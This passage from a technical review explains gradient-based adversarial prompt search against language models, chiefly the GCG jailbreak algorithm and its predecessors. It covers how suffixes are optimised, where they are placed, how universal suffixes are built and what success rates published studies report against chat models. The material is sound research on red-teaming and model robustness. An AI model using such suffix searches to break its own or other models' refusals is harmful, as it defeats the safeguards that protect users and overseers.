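The strongest doubts about the gradient's usefulness come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which compared ordinary GCG with a version that proposed replacement tokens at random. The paper studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. On a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, the random version did about as well as ordinary GCG and sometimes better. The researchers suggest that the loss is too irregular for local slopes to help much, and they cite RAILS, a gradient-free search that matched gradient-based jailbreaks. They conclude that access to gradients brings limited benefit in attacks of this kind, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model and one task.

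*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) found that GCG succeeded about as often with a predicted gradient, which takes less compute, as with the exact one. This shows that GCG can tolerate errors in the gradient, since it still tests every candidate exactly. The paper did not try random proposals with the same exact tests, so it doesn't show that the gradient is unnecessary.

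Some simple arithmetic shows how random proposals could match a gradient that carries real information. If a fraction q of the available swaps would lower the loss, the chance that a batch of B random swaps contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^B

If q is 1 per cent, 512 random tests have over a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one helpful swap. A gradient can hardly raise that chance, though it could still find a better swap. With only 20 tests, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Helpful swaps may also become rarer as the suffix improves. If q drops to 0.1 per cent, 512 random tests find one about 40 per cent of the time, and tripling the share of helpful swaps in the pool would raise that to 79 per cent. Even a weak gradient signal would be useful at that stage, or with a small batch.

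## Automatic prompt search before 2023

Researchers were using gradients to search for prompts several years before GCG, mostly for purposes other than breaking refusals. Their methods fall into two families. Token-swapping searches keep the prompt as real text and change one token at a time. Continuous relaxations instead optimize numbers that need not match any text, such as weights for mixing tokens or free vectors in the embedding space. They must convert these numbers to real tokens at the end, which can raise the loss again.

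### Methods that swap real tokens

HotFlip altered one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short token sequence that would push a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. An attacker could find such a trigger with one model and give it to people who had no access to any model's weights.

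The search for a universal adversarial trigger starts with a filler such as "the the the" and adds it to each example in a batch. It computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen prediction, averaged over the batch, and uses HotFlip's estimate to list the most promising tokens for each trigger position. A beam search then goes through the positions from left to right, measures the actual loss of the altered triggers on the batch, and keeps the best few. These steps repeat with new batches.

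In one test, Wallace and colleagues used a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding a single word to it cut the model's accuracy from 89.5 to 0.03 per cent. This was partly because the most effective words appeared mainly in contradictions in the training data. The closest precedent for GCG was a six-token trigger for GPT-2, which they found by raising the probability of racist example texts. GPT-2 then wrote 100 samples, 63 of which contained explicitly racist statements. But GPT-2 had no refusal training for the trigger to overcome.

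*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what language models have learned. It studied masked models, which fill in a blank anywhere in a text. A model may have learned a fact but fail to produce it because the prompt is badly worded, so AutoPrompt searches for better wording. A prompt about birthplaces, for example, consists of a person's name, five or seven trigger tokens and a blank, with the same trigger tokens for every person.

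At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the trigger and uses the gradient to rank the vocabulary. It runs the model on each of the k best-ranked tokens and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most probable. It uses one batch of examples for ranking and another for testing the candidates, and returns the prompt that did best on held-out examples. With these prompts, the top prediction of BERT, a masked language model from Google, was correct for 43.3 per cent of facts, compared with 34.1 per cent for the best earlier single prompts. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and known answers from the trigger so that the prompts couldn't supply the facts themselves. They acknowledged that the greedy search was "sometimes brittle".

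The third method, ARCA, searches for a prompt and an output together. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built it to find unexpected behaviour before a model's release, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. If x is the prompt and o the output, ARCA maximises

φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

Here φ scores how well the pair fits the description, and the second term favours outputs the model would produce. The constant λ balances the two.

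ARCA cycles through the tokens of both texts and updates one at a time. Like AutoPrompt, it ranks the vocabulary, computes the exact objective for the k best-ranked tokens and takes the best of those. It differs in how it ranks them:

- For an output token, the gradient of log p(o | x) reflects only the token's effect on later tokens, and misses how likely the model is to produce the token itself. For the last output token this gradient is zero. ARCA computes the missing part exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token.
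- ARCA averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, where HotFlip and AutoPrompt use only the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues conjectured that the average is a better guide to distant tokens.

In the worked example with tokens A to F, the gradient at A predicted that swapping in the distant token C would lower the loss by 8, but the swap actually raises it by 2. Averaging the gradients at all six tokens reduces the predicted drop to about 3.3. C still ranks first, so the exact tests remain necessary.

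In one experiment, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a given US senator. ARCA succeeded 72 per cent of the time on average, and AutoPrompt 58 per cent. Because the output was fixed in this task, the first change did not affect the ranking, and the gain came from averaging.

### Methods that relax the choice of token

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, a method for making classifiers mislabel news stories and reviews while keeping the wording natural and the meaning close to the original. GBDA searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. A table Θ defines this distribution, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each vocabulary token. A higher entry makes that token more probable at that position.

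Drawing tokens from these probabilities would leave gradient descent with nothing to follow, because a small change in Θ either leaves a drawn token as it was or replaces it outright. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which turns the draw into a mixture. At a given position, token v gets the weight

w(v) = exp((Θ(v) + g(v)) / T) / Σ exp((Θ(u) + g(u)) / T)

where g is random noise, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is a constant called the temperature. The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by w. Suppose there are only two tokens, and Θ + g is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 73 per cent the first token and 27 per cent the second. At 0.1 it is more than 99.99 per cent the first token, which is almost a real choice.

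Each step of GBDA draws a batch of ten mixtures, computes the loss and adjusts Θ by gradient descent. The loss includes penalties for unnatural wording and for changes in meaning. After 100 steps, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities, stopping when the classifier mislabels one. In a test on news topics, GBDA reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced PEZ, which works with free vectors instead of mixtures. They used it mainly to find text prompts that make an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. PEZ starts with copies of real token embeddings and repeats three steps:

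1. Find the real token embedding nearest to each free vector.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at those real tokens.
3. Use that gradient to move the free vectors.

After the last round, PEZ outputs the tokens nearest to its free vectors. It evaluates real text at every step, but it counts as a continuous relaxation because it updates the free vectors from round to round.

PEZ keeps the free vectors between steps, so small movements can add up. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each step moves 0.1 towards 1. A search that rounds to the nearest token after every step returns to 0 each time. The free vector in PEZ reaches 0.6 after six steps, and the nearest token is then the one at 1. Wen and colleagues noted that methods that round after every step can stall in this way without careful tuning of the step size. Wallace and colleagues had also tried rounding after every step,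 and found that token swaps converged faster.

PEZ avoids the many forward passes that AutoPrompt runs to test candidates. Images generated from its eight-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals on one image collection. An existing tool scored 0.707, but used about 77 tokens, a separate captioning model and a large bank of ready-made phrases.

### What rounding can cost

A small example shows how a relaxed solution can lose its low loss. Suppose an attacker is choosing one token, embeddings have two coordinates, and the target loss is

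(x − 1)² + 16y²

The vocabulary has three tokens. The target loss is a negative log probability, so each loss corresponds to a probability of producing the target string.

| Input | Embedding | Loss | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | (1, 0) | 0 | 100% |
| Token A | (0, 0) | 1 | 37% |
| Token B | (2, 0) | 1 | 37% |
| Token C | (1, 0.5) | 4 | 2% |

The mixture of A and B makes the target certain, but replacing it with either real token lowers the probability to 37 per cent. The nearest token is C, which is 0.5 away from the mixture, while A and B are each 1 away. Choosing C is worse because the loss rises steeply in its direction, which can't be seen from distance alone. A search that tested all three tokens would choose A or B.

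PEZ has some protection against this error because it computes its gradient at the nearest real token. If its free vector is at (1, 0), the nearest token is C, where the gradient is (0, 16). With a step size of 0.1, the free vector moves to (1, −1.6), which is closer to A and B than to C. Ordinary gradient descent would stay at (1, 0), where the loss is zero, and round to C at the end.

Mixtures cause a further problem when several positions depend on each other. Suppose each of three positions can hold "cat" or "dog", and the loss is (d − 1)², where d is the total weight on "dog". A mixture with one third "dog" at every position has a loss of 0. Picking the more probable token each time gives three cats and a loss of 1. If the attacker instead draws each token at random with these weights, a draw contains exactly one dog with probability

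3 · (1/3) · (2/3)² = 4/9

and ten draws include at least one such text more than 99 per cent of the time. This is why GBDA samples repeatedly, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some samples may fail even when the relaxed loss is low. Sampling helps much less when only one combination works. If each of twenty positions gives its correct token a probability of one half, a draw gets all twenty right about once in a million tries.

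Wen and colleagues' results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost when prompts must be made of real tokens. They searched for prompts that would help GPT-2 sort news stories by topic, with four training examples per topic. Accuracy was 58.3 per cent without an added prompt, 74.2 per cent with tokens found by PEZ and 79.9 per cent with vectors that did not have to become tokens. They also cited earlier work in which simply rounding trained vectors to the nearest tokens badly reduced performance.

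Relaxations did poorly at making a language model produce an exact output. In the senator experiment, GBDA never succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time. A classifier is easier to attack, since GBDA can start from an existing text and only has to change it enough to cross the decision boundary. Not every relaxation has this weakness. *Claudini* (2026) compared how well attack algorithms, given equal compute, could make five models produce random ten-token sequences. The average loss was 7.1 for ARCA, 8.2 for the trigger search and 9.2 for AutoPrompt, but only 4.5 for ADC, a relaxation from 2024.

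### Testing the attacks on solvable problems

By mid-2023, these methods had performed poorly against chat models. The June study by Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase 8 per cent of the time, and GBDA did so 1 per cent of the time.

When the adversarial tokens came before the user's question instead of after it, ARCA succeeded 6 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 2 per cent on a LLaMA chat model. Safety training can't explain the failures on the LLaMA model, which had none, so this comparison already pointed to weak attacks.

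For a more direct test, Carlini and colleagues constructed problems that they knew had solutions. They took short passages from Wikipedia and ran GPT-2 with many different token sequences in front of each one, sampling a million sequences when there were too many to try. They kept passages that nearly always led to the same next token but occasionally to another. For example, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but if the preceding text is "The first name [", the model may close the bracket instead. An attack passed if it found any preceding sequence that made GPT-2 produce the rare token.

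The targets had a probability of about one in a million, and the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues then made the task easier by giving the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
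| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times the tokens, ARCA left more than two thirds of the problems unsolved. An attack that misses so many solutions on GPT-2 can't establish that Vicuna has none, but the test doesn't show that Vicuna has any. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 because brute force took a lot of compute, and their targets were rare tokens rather than harmful replies.

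### Why they expected stronger attacks

Carlini and colleagues provided the missing evidence about safety-trained models by attacking them with images. The systems they attacked convert a picture into vectors and pass these to a language model alongside the embeddings of the user's words, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels without rounding anything to a token. Starting from random images and taking at most 500 steps, they made every system they tested produce the chosen toxic text in every case.

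One of these systems, MiniGPT-4, feeds its image vectors to a Vicuna model with unchanged weights. So there were inputs that made a safety-trained language model misbehave, and ordinary gradient descent could find them.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed, because the models were vulnerable to continuous inputs and existing text attacks missed known solutions. Neither reason proves the conjecture. A picture can produce vectors that match no token, so the harmful inputs might all have lain in the gaps between real tokens. The conjecture depended on the vocabulary being rich enough to express some harmful inputs too.

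GCG confirmed that prediction for Vicuna the following month, using a search that swaps tokens. Zou and colleagues described it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt that considers every position at each step instead of choosing one in advance.

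## The greedy coordinate gradient algorithm step by step

Zou and colleagues present GCG as Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the full prompt, the positions that the search may change, the loss, and three numbers: k, the size of the candidate pool at each position; B, the size of the search batch; and T, the number of steps. The tokens at all other positions, including the chat template and the user's request, stay fixed.

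The suffix starts as filler, such as twenty exclamation marks. Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute the one-hot gradient of the target loss at every suffix position, using one forward and one backward pass.
2. At each position, put the k tokens with the most negative gradient into the candidate pool.
3. Make B copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's pool.
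4. Run the model on every copy to get its exact loss.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new current suffix.

After T steps, the algorithm returns the current suffix. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) points out that the number of tokens in the suffix stays the same, because the algorithm only swaps tokens.

### One step on a toy suffix

Suppose a chatbot refuses questions about baking, and the suffix is "! ! !", with a loss of 5.4. To keep the example small, let k be 2 and B be 4. The three pools then hold six possible swaps, and the search tests four of them. The tokens and losses in the table are invented.

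| Copy | Position changed | Suffix | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ! lamp ! | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3 | ! ! cloud | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1 | river ! ! | 6.0 |
| 4 | 3 | ! ! tram | 5.6 |

The search keeps "! ! cloud", which lowers the loss by 0.7 and so doubles the probability of the target string from about 0.45 to 0.9 per cent. "Lamp" also lowered the loss, but GCG makes only one swap per step because two helpful swaps may work badly together. Either of the two untested swaps might have been better. In the next step, the search computes a new gradient at "! ! cloud" and draws new copies. It can again change any of the three positions, so it may later replace "cloud" as well.

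Now suppose the best copy in the next batch has a loss of 4.9. Algorithm 1 adopts it anyway, because the listing has no check that the new suffix is better than the old one. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, and the suffix at the end of a run isn't always the best one found.

Other versions handle this differently. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses GCG to recover the input that produced a given output, accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a software package for running the search, records the loss at every step and returns the string with the lowest loss.

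### How much of the search space a run covers

In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, k was 256, B was 512 and T was 500. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the numbers work out like this:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single swaps | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Swaps in the candidate pools | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Swaps tested in one step | B | 512 |
| Tests in a full run | 512 × 500 | 256,000 |

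The pools contain 0.8 per cent of the possible swaps, and each batch tests about a tenth of those. The chance that a batch includes the single best swap in the pools is

1 − (1 − 1/5,120)^512 ≈ 0.095

so GCG misses it about nine times out of ten. It does much better at finding a good swap. The chance of drawing at least one of the best ten is 63 per cent, and for the best fifty it is over 99 per cent. The search is greedy only in the sense that it takes the best of what it has tested.

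Some of the tests are wasted. If the draws are independent, a batch of 512 contains about 487 different suffixes on average, so around 5 per cent of the tests are repeats. A copy can also come out unchanged, because the current token can appear in its own position's pool. Li and colleagues found in their work on Faster-GCG that about 6 per cent of the suffixes GCG tested were repeats.

A run makes at most 500 swaps, or 25 per position on average, so the search can revise most of its early choices many times. The 500-step limit is a convention, not part of the algorithm. nanoGCG defaults to 250 steps with the same pools and batches, which halves the number of tests to 128,000. *GPT, But Backwards* used 700 steps of 700 candidates, or about 490,000 tests. Results reported for "GCG" in two papers may therefore reflect very different amounts of computation per suffix.

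### The change from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt chooses a single position before each step and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all the positions and makes the replacement that gives the lowest loss.

Suppose only two of the 20 positions have any swap that would lower the loss. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it chooses one of those two in one step out of ten, and the other nine steps can't lower the loss. GCG uses about 51 of its 512 tests on those two positions in every step, but it tests fewer tokens at each position, about 26 on average.

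That is usually a good trade-off, because further tests at the same position become less useful. Zou and colleagues gave both methods pools of 256 tokens and batches of 512. Each position therefore had only 256 candidate swaps, so if AutoPrompt filled its batch from one position's pool, at least half of its tests were repeats. These settings may explain some of AutoPrompt's disadvantage in their comparison.

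Zou and colleagues called the change "seemingly minor" and were surprised by how much it helped. They also suspected that combining GCG with ARCA's better token ranking could improve it, but they kept the simpler method.

### Results on single requests

Zou and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on the 100 strings and 100 behaviours from AdvBench that they used for GCG, again with a separate search for each item. They used the models' default chat templates. Every method optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. For PEZ and GBDA, the two continuous relaxations, they ran 16 random starts per item and kept the best result.

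| Model | Method | Exact strings | Loss on strings | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 11% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% |

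These figures come from the paper's results table, which gives 57 per cent for GCG's strings on Llama-2. One passage in the paper's text gives 55 per cent.

GCG and AutoPrompt differ most clearly on the exact strings, and their losses help to explain why. These losses are probably averages per token, as is usual in this kind of software. If so, AutoPrompt's average of 0.5 on Vicuna would mean a total loss of 8 for a typical string of 16 tokens, or a probability of about 0.03 per cent for the whole string. GCG's average of 0.1 would mean a total loss of 1.6 and a probability of 20 per cent. GCG's loss on Vicuna fell quickly at the start of a run and then more slowly.

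GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is much smaller on the behaviours than on the strings. AutoPrompt nearly matched GCG on Vicuna and trailed it by 11 percentage points on Llama-2. That gap could be chance, since there were only 100 requests and many were near-duplicates. The evidence that GCG is the better optimiser therefore comes mainly from the strings.

GCG's compute was less closely matched to that of PEZ and GBDA than to AutoPrompt's. PEZ and GBDA each ran 16 starts of 500 steps, or 8,000 gradient computations per item. GCG computed only 500 gradients but also ran 256,000 exact tests. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, PEZ and GBDA each used roughly a tenth of GCG's compute. Their losses were so high that more steps might not have been enough, but the table doesn't show whether they would have been.

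### Suffixes have to survive as text

A public chatbot accepts only text, so an attacker has to submit the suffix as text, which the chatbot's software then splits into tokens again. These tokens may differ from the ones the search chose. For example, the tokens "sun" and "flower" placed side by side become the text "sunflower". If the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the software will probably use it. The model then receives one token where the search had optimised two, so the loss computed during the search no longer applies.

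The usual remedy is to convert each candidate to text, tokenize it again, and discard it if the tokens change. The nanoGCG package does this by default. It also excludes tokens with non-ASCII characters unless the user allows them. Since the filter removes some candidates, a step may test fewer than B suffixes.

According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a software toolbox for testing attacks, checking the suffix alone is not enough because tokens can also merge where the suffix meets the text around it. If a request ends in "bread" and the suffix begins with the token "s", the text reads "breads", which may have a token of its own. In that case, the suffix passes the check by itself but fails once attached to the request. The toolbox therefore converts the whole conversation to text and back to tokens.

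In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this stricter check caught 2 per cent more impossible sequences than existing filters, and the extra cases appeared in 94 per cent of the runs. In some cases, up to 15 per cent of the candidates that had passed the older filters could not be produced by typing any text. Together with other corrections, such as to spacing and end-of-turn markers, the check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28 per cent on some models.

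Rejecting candidates makes the attack stronger because the search no longer uses steps to improve sequences that the model will never receive. The 28 per cent covers all the corrections together, so the filter's own contribution could be much smaller. But the weights, test requests and attack algorithm were the same before and after the corrections, so details of tokenisation alone can shift a published success rate considerably.

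### Where the search gets stuck

When two swaps help only if made together, GCG can reach a local minimum, a suffix that no single swap improves. Because Algorithm 1 always adopts the best copy in the batch, it then moves to a slightly worse suffix, from which it may return immediately to the local minimum or reach a better suffix. With the stricter rule in *GPT, But Backwards*, the search stays at the local minimum and keeps drawing new batches, none of which can contain an improvement.

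A run can also stall before it reaches a local minimum if the swaps that would lower the loss lie outside the candidate pools or are too rare for most batches to contain one.

Always moving to a new suffix can make the search unstable, which is easiest to see when the suffix is very short. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) describes 100 steps of GCG on Vicuna-7B with a one-token suffix. The loss was unstable, and the search kept switching between tokens. The tokens it chose most often all worked less well than some single characters that the researchers had tried without any search. The paper attributes the instability to random sampling. The lack of a check on whether each swap lowers the loss probably contributed too, since a one-token search has to give up even the best token if that token isn't in its own pool of replacements, whereas a bad swap in a 20-token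 suffix leaves the other 19 tokens in place.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the greedy choice ties the search too closely to local gradients, so it may settle on poor suffixes or give unstable results across prompts. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that one long run misses better suffixes. They searched for suffixes that work on many requests, and replaced a run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then continued four of the resulting suffixes for 50 steps each, keeping the total at 500. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate measured by the HarmBench classifier rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent.

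A good part of that gain came from a new rule for choosing suffixes, rather than from the shorter runs. The rule, introduced by Xiao and colleagues, gives more weight to the requests that are hardest to break. They applied it twice, once to pick the four suffixes to continue and once to pick the final one. Using it only for the first choice gave 55.0 per cent, and using it only for the second gave 65.2 per cent.

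### Where to put the tokens

Algorithm 1 accepts any set of positions for the changeable tokens, and nanoGCG lets the user put the block of them anywhere in a message. Putting the block at the end saves computation. These models process text from left to right, so their calculations for a token don't depend on what comes after it. A program can therefore process the template and the request once and reuse the results in every test, as nanoGCG does. If the block came first, every swap would change the calculations for the whole request.

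In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared placing the adversarial tokens before the request with placing them after it. They tested five open chat models on 100 requests sampled from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. They ran GCG once for each placement, then moved each finished block of tokens to the other end of the request and counted how often it worked in at least one of the two positions.

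| Model | Optimised and used as prefix | Same block, either place | Optimised and used as suffix | Same block, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The suffix did better on four of the five models, and the prefix did better on Qwen2.5. With 100 requests, only the gaps on Qwen2.5 and Mistral are large enough to stand out. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk. That is true in a limited sense, but a block tried in two positions can't do worse than a block tried in one. A fairer comparison would also allow a second try at the original position, for instance with a suffix from another run.

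Position mattered more when a suffix was used on a model other than the one it was optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 24 per cent of requests when placed at the end, and for 73 per cent when success at either the front or the end counted. So at least 49 per cent must have worked at the front, about twice the rate at the end, where GCG had optimised them. A second attempt at the end would have been very unlikely to add as much.

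The tokens can also go inside the request. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 50 AdvBench requests, inserting five tokens at each possible point in turn, including both ends. After 100 steps, the end had not given the lowest loss for any request. This is weaker evidence against suffixes than it sounds, because each request has many insertion points. With 15 equally good points, the end would give the lowest loss for only about three of the 50 requests on average, and there would be about a 3 per cent chance of it doing so for none. The scan suggests that the end was somewhat worse than a typical position, at least for short blocks of tokens and short runs.

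Testing every position like this takes too much compute for an ordinary attack. SlotGCG instead inserts a probe token at every point and runs the model once. It gives each probe an attention score, which measures how heavily the model draws on that probe when processing the template tokens just before the reply. It then divides the 20 changeable tokens among the positions, giving more to those with higher scores, and runs GCG as usual. Jeong and colleagues counted successes with a keyword check, then GPT-4, then a check by hand.

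| Model | GCG with a suffix | GCG with SlotGCG placement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 68% | 68% |

The average rose from 66.7 to 80.0 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from the three Llama models. Successful attacks on Llama-2-7B also needed fewer steps, 41 on average instead of 138. Mistral and Vicuna were already easy to attack with an ordinary suffix, so they had little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why Qwen-2.5 stayed at 68 per cent.

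It isn't clear how much of the gain on the Llama models comes from the attention scores. Part of it may come from spreading the tokens out. In an earlier test, Jeong and colleagues scattered the 20 tokens at random points in the request, and the successful runs reached a lower loss faster than ordinary GCG did. Eddoubi and colleagues found that a prefix was no better than a suffix on Llama-2, which is compatible with this explanation because they kept the tokens in one block and tried only the two ends of the request.

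## One suffix for many requests and several models

Algorithm 1 finds a separate suffix for each request. A universal suffix works on many requests, so the attacker doesn't need to run a new search for each one. Zou and colleagues searched for universal suffixes with Algorithm 2, which runs GCG on a list of training requests.

### Algorithm 2

The search begins with only the first request on the list. Each step then follows Algorithm 1, with three changes:

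1. To fill the candidate pools, the search computes a gradient for each request added so far, clips it to unit norm, and ranks tokens by the sum of these gradients.
2. It tests every copy of the suffix with every one of these requests and keeps the copy with the lowest total loss.
3. If the new suffix succeeds on all of them, it adds the next request.

Each request keeps its own target string, so the requests share only the suffix.

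The search clips each request's gradient to unit norm, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Without this clipping, a request with a large gradient could determine the candidate pool by itself.

| Request | Raw scores (lamp, cloud) | Clipped scores (lamp, cloud) |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | (−8, 6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Cake | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Biscuits | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) |
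| Total | (−6.8, 4.4) | (0.4, −1.0) |

"Lamp" has the lower raw total, but only because of the bread request. After clipping, "cloud" has the lower total, and it is also the better token for two of the three requests.

The search adds the losses without clipping them. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of two target strings,

−log q₁ − log q₂ = −log(q₁ · q₂)

so the lowest total loss gives the highest product of the probabilities. A request whose target string already has a probability of 90 per cent can lower the total by at most 0.11, while one at 1 per cent can lower it by up to 4.6. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from requests that still fail. A swap can also make one request worse if it helps the others more, which is why the search checks all the earlier requests again before adding another.

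Zou and colleagues found that adding requests one at a time worked better than using all of them from the start. It also saves computation, because the early steps use fewer requests and so need fewer tests. With all 25 requests and a search batch of 512, each step needs 12,800 tests, and 500 steps need 6.4 million, as many as 25 separate runs of 500 steps. However, a difficult request early in the list can hold up the search, and the requests after it may never be used.

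### Results on 25 requests

Zou and colleagues trained one suffix for each model on 25 AdvBench behaviours and tested it on 100 others. They did the same with the three older search methods.

| Model | Method | Training requests | Held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 100% | 98% |
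| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 88% | 84% |

GCG did almost as well on the held-out requests as on the 25 training requests, so the suffixes had not just adapted to the training requests. But AdvBench is so repetitive that many held-out requests closely resemble a training request. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of AdvBench's instructions contain the word "bomb".

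Liu and colleagues tested ordinary GCG on different data, from HarmBench. On Llama-2, the suffix worked on 21.7 per cent of the training requests and 19.5 per cent of the test requests. On a Mistral model, the figures were 84.4 and 81.7 per cent. Success again carried over from the training requests to new ones, but the success rate on Llama-2 was far below the 84 per cent in the original paper. Both the requests and the judge were different, so the comparison doesn't show which lowered the figure.

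Chance may also have affected the results. Meade and colleagues repeated the AdvBench experiment three times per model, using a keyword check similar to the original.

| Model | Requests | Best of three runs | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Training | 96.2% | 88.5% | 13.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | Held-out | 93.3% | 75.8% | 20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Training | 84.6% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
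| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Held-out | 59.7% | 38.0% | 19.8 |

The best run on Llama-2 came close to the original result on the training requests, but the average run was much weaker.

### Why a shared suffix beat separate ones

On Llama-2, the shared suffix worked on 88 per cent of its training requests, while suffixes fitted to one request each had worked on only 56 per cent. This is surprising because a separate suffix has the easier task. If s* is the shared suffix and Lᵢ is the target loss for request i, then

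min Lᵢ(s) ≤ Lᵢ(s*)

where the minimum is over all suffixes of the same length. Each separate search could in principle have found the shared suffix itself, or something with a lower loss. Its failures must therefore come from the search, or from the imperfect link between a low loss and a harmful reply.

The 88 per cent also depends more on chance, because it comes from a single run, while the 56 per cent averages over 100 separate runs. The three runs by Meade and colleagues averaged 50 per cent on their training requests, so a typical shared suffix may be no better than separate ones. The shared search also used more computation per suffix, since it tested each candidate on up to 25 requests.

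However, chance can't explain everything. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) used ordinary GCG to optimise a suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on all 50. A judge model assessed the replies. On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34 per cent of the time, but the best one worked on 88 per cent of the 50 requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2 and 18 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gave 92 per cent for the best suffix on Llama-2.

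The best of 50 suffixes should have some advantage, and Huang and colleagues inflated its score a little by choosing and scoring it on the same requests. It is more puzzling that the average suffix did better across all 50 requests than the suffixes did on their own requests, which means an attacker with one request in mind would have had a better chance by running the search on a different one.

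Huang and colleagues offer three reasons:

- **Variation between runs.** GCG stops far from the best possible suffix. When they restarted it with ten random seeds, the suffixes differed widely in how many requests they worked on.
- **The source request.** Over ten runs each, the five best requests to train on produced significantly stronger suffixes than the five worst.
- **A poor loss.** The target loss for a request may lead the search into an especially bad local minimum for that same request.

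Training on 25 requests probably helps with the third problem, because a suffix that lowers 25 different target losses can't depend much on the wording of one request or target string.

These results suggest that one could also get a universal suffix by running many single-request searches and keeping the suffix that works on the most requests. Choosing it takes little extra work, since trying 50 suffixes on 50 requests requires only 2,500 replies.

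### Several models and closed chatbots

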